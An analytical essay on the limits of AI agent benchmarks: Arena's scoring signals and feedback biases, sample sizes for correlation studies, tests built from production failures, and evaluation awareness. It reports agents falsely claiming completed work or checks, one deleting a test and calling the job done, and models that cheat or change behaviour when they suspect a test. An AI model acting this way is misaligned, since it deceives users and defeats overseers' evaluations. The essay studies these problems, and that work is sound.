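According to its help page of November 2026, Arena gives equal weight to four signals:

| Signal | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Task completion | Whether the user's final click on the task is approval or disapproval |
| Praise vs complaint | Whether the user's messages contain more explicit praise than complaint |
| Steerability | Whether the agent's next response satisfies a user who has corrected it |
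| Bash reliability | How few tries the agent needs to recover from its own faulty command |

An earlier version also counted calls to tools that don't exist.

The choice of signals affects the ranking. The Coding Index of November 22 covers 69 models and more than a million sessions. Claude Fable 5.2 leads it by 107 points, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores eight points higher than Fable on task completion, so Fable's overall lead must come from the other signals. The median task costs $33.11 with Fable and $8.38 with Sonnet. Someone who only wants finished tasks may prefer Sonnet for its lower price, even if the eight-point difference is noise.

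Because the score is relative, it doesn't show how often an agent succeeds. A model that completes 70% of its tasks is 10 points above an average of 60%. If stronger models join and the average rises to 65%, its advantage halves even though the model hasn't changed.

Random assignment also doesn't make Arena's users representative. Arena publishes a fraction of the data it collects, according to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, so people with confidential work presumably avoid it. Arena also runs all the models in its own scaffold, and some may do better in their makers' products.

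A less obvious bias arises after the model has been assigned, when users decide whether to give feedback. In this example, two models are equally good, but people are more likely to leave without clicking when model Y fails:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, of 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Clicks on approve | 35 | 35 |
| Clicks on disapprove | 15 | 6 |
| Apparent success rate | 70% | 85% |

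Arena asks users for feedback before they continue, which should reduce the bias from missing feedback, but users who have given up may close the page instead. Arena could check for this bias by having reviewers grade a random sample of tasks, including those without feedback.

Steerability has a similar weakness because it covers only sessions in which a user corrected the agent. If a strong model makes mistakes only on very hard tasks, its mistakes will be harder to fix than a weak model's careless ones. Arena also sometimes switches to another model when a response is likely to fail and break the session. Switching helps the user, but it will hide some of the original model's failures if the score still credits the whole session to that model.

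Users can also be wrong to approve an agent's work. Arena calls it "bluffing" when an agent presents incomplete work as complete. A user who believes the agent will click approve, so a persuasive agent could gain points by hiding its failures. Arena now has a separate Alignment Index, which compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions at launch. In those sessions, even leading models sometimes claimed to have performed checks that they hadn't. A programmer may not discover such a false claim until weeks after the session has been scored.

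### Too little data for a correlation

*Beyond Static Leaderboards*, a position paper from June 2026, proposes ranking benchmarks and agents by evidence beyond the average score. It defines predictive validity as the correlation between agents' ranks on the tasks used for scoring and their ranks on other tasks. The paper states that the empirical tests are still to be done. The three tests it proposes use held-out tasks, different parts of a benchmark and adversarial tasks, so passing all three would not show that a score predicts results with real users.

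*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that, across eight benchmarks, agents' rankings held up better than their absolute scores when researchers used only some of the tasks. Rankings may plausibly also carry over to real use better than scores do, although tasks from the same benchmark resemble each other more than they resemble a customer's work.

A study of real use would need many models. Suppose a researcher finds a correlation of 0.8 between test scores and results in use. With six models, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.98, so the scores might be useless or almost perfect. With 69 models, the number in Arena's Coding Index, the interval would be 0.69 to 0.87. (It should be somewhat wider in practice, because several of the 69 entries are the same model at different settings.)

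Even a high correlation between benchmark scores and behavior in use might not help a buyer. Models released two years apart differ so much that almost any sensible test will rank them correctly. Most buyers are choosing between a few of the best current models, so a researcher would have to check the correlation within that group separately.

In a small OpenAI comparison, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. They compared safety evaluations with production (real use) in situations that required similar decisions, and all six models did worse in the evaluations. A safety score can therefore be too pessimistic, although many people worry mainly about models that behave well only when someone is testing them.

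### Turning failures into test tasks

A developer can make a test more relevant by building it from failures in real use. After incidents with a long-running model led OpenAI to pause internal deployment, it wrote adversarial tests based on the failures. It reports that improving the model's performance on these tests led to safer behaviour in production. But OpenAI also changed the model's training and added monitoring of whole runs, so its account doesn't show how much of the improvement the tests would have predicted on their own.

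The main weakness of this approach is that nobody can write a test for a failure nobody noticed. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. One agent, asked to update a set of software tests, deleted a test it couldn't convert and then said the conversion was complete. The remaining code passed its checks, so the user had little reason to complain.

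Suppose an agent causes 100 obvious failures and 100 hidden ones, and users report half of the obvious failures but only 5% of the hidden ones. A benchmark built from the reports has 50 obvious failures and 5 hidden ones. If the developer fixes 80% of the obvious failures and none of the hidden ones, failures on the benchmark fall by 73%, from 55 to 15. In real use they fall by only 40%, from 200 to 120.

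Reviewing a random sample of sessions would find some of the hidden failures. If they occur in 2% of sessions, a sample of 1,000 should contain about 20. Reading that many sessions by hand takes a lot of work, and a model reviewing them may accept the same false claims the user did. Review may also get harder. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Still, random review gives hidden failures some chance of being added to the benchmark.

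Another option is to test a new model on conversations from real use, whether or not anything went wrong in them. In OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the new model responds to the beginnings of recent conversations, with identifying details removed. This can reveal kinds of misbehaviour that no earlier model showed, which testing on a collection of old failures can't do reliably. The method is easier to use with chatbots than with agents, because the files and websites that an agent used last month may have changed. People may also use the new model for different things.

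Few outsiders can repeat this work. OpenAI notes that AI companies usually can't share private conversations with independent researchers, so the best evidence of how a model behaves is often available only to the company that built it.

### When developers and models recognise the test

Once a benchmark affects sales or safety decisions, developers have a reason to train for it. Scores can then rise faster than performance in use, even if no answers leak. For example, a developer might collect thousands of tasks in the benchmark's format and neglect other jobs that are just as common.

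One way to measure this dependence is to change a familiar detail and watch the scores. *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026) describes Ante, a continuously running competition between agents that can use hints. The organisers periodically change the wording and encoding of the hints, but not the rules or the task. After several changes, some of the best agents got worse immediately, while agents that didn't seem to use hints were barely affected. Average performance recovered within hours. The agents may have adapted by themselves, or their owners may have updated them. Ante has one narrow task and can't verify which models take part, but other benchmarks could use the same method.

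Models can also recognise when they are being tested. According to Hsu and Arnesen, models often say so, speculate about what the test is for, and occasionally change their behaviour in response. A model's suspicion makes its score less reliable only if it changes how the model behaves.

How test awareness affects behaviour is therefore more important than how often models suspect a test, but companies publish less about it. Cheema's post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) examines Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judging model linked internal signs of test awareness to a choice Mythos made. According to cheema, the report gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made Mythos behave better or worse, or by how much.

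Experiments that tell models about the evaluation they are in give mixed results. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick, explicitly tentative test using a task that tempted models to cheat. When a line was added saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. However, Hsu and Arnesen found no significant change when they told models only that they were being evaluated. Performance shifted substantially when they told a model the evaluation's correct objective, and shifted in the opposite direction when they told it a wrong one.

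I think these results may be compatible. The line in peralice's test mentioned "agent behaviour", which hinted at what the benchmark measured, and Fable 5.2 may have guessed the rest. Wrong guesses could also explain why models did worse in OpenAI's evaluations than in production, since the gaps were largest for the models that most often stated an incorrect objective. For example, a model that thinks it is being tested for persistence might ignore a warning that it would heed in ordinary work.

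Fable 5.2 also cheated on a Terminal-Bench task that had known flaws but wasn't designed as a trap. A low cheating rate on obvious traps may therefore be a poor predictor of cheating on ordinary tasks with weak graders. To estimate how a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behavior on a particular test, evaluators could randomly vary hints about the test's purpose and compare the results with similar decisions in real use. But a hint in the prompt may affect a model differently from a suspicion it forms by itself, which evaluators can't assign at random.
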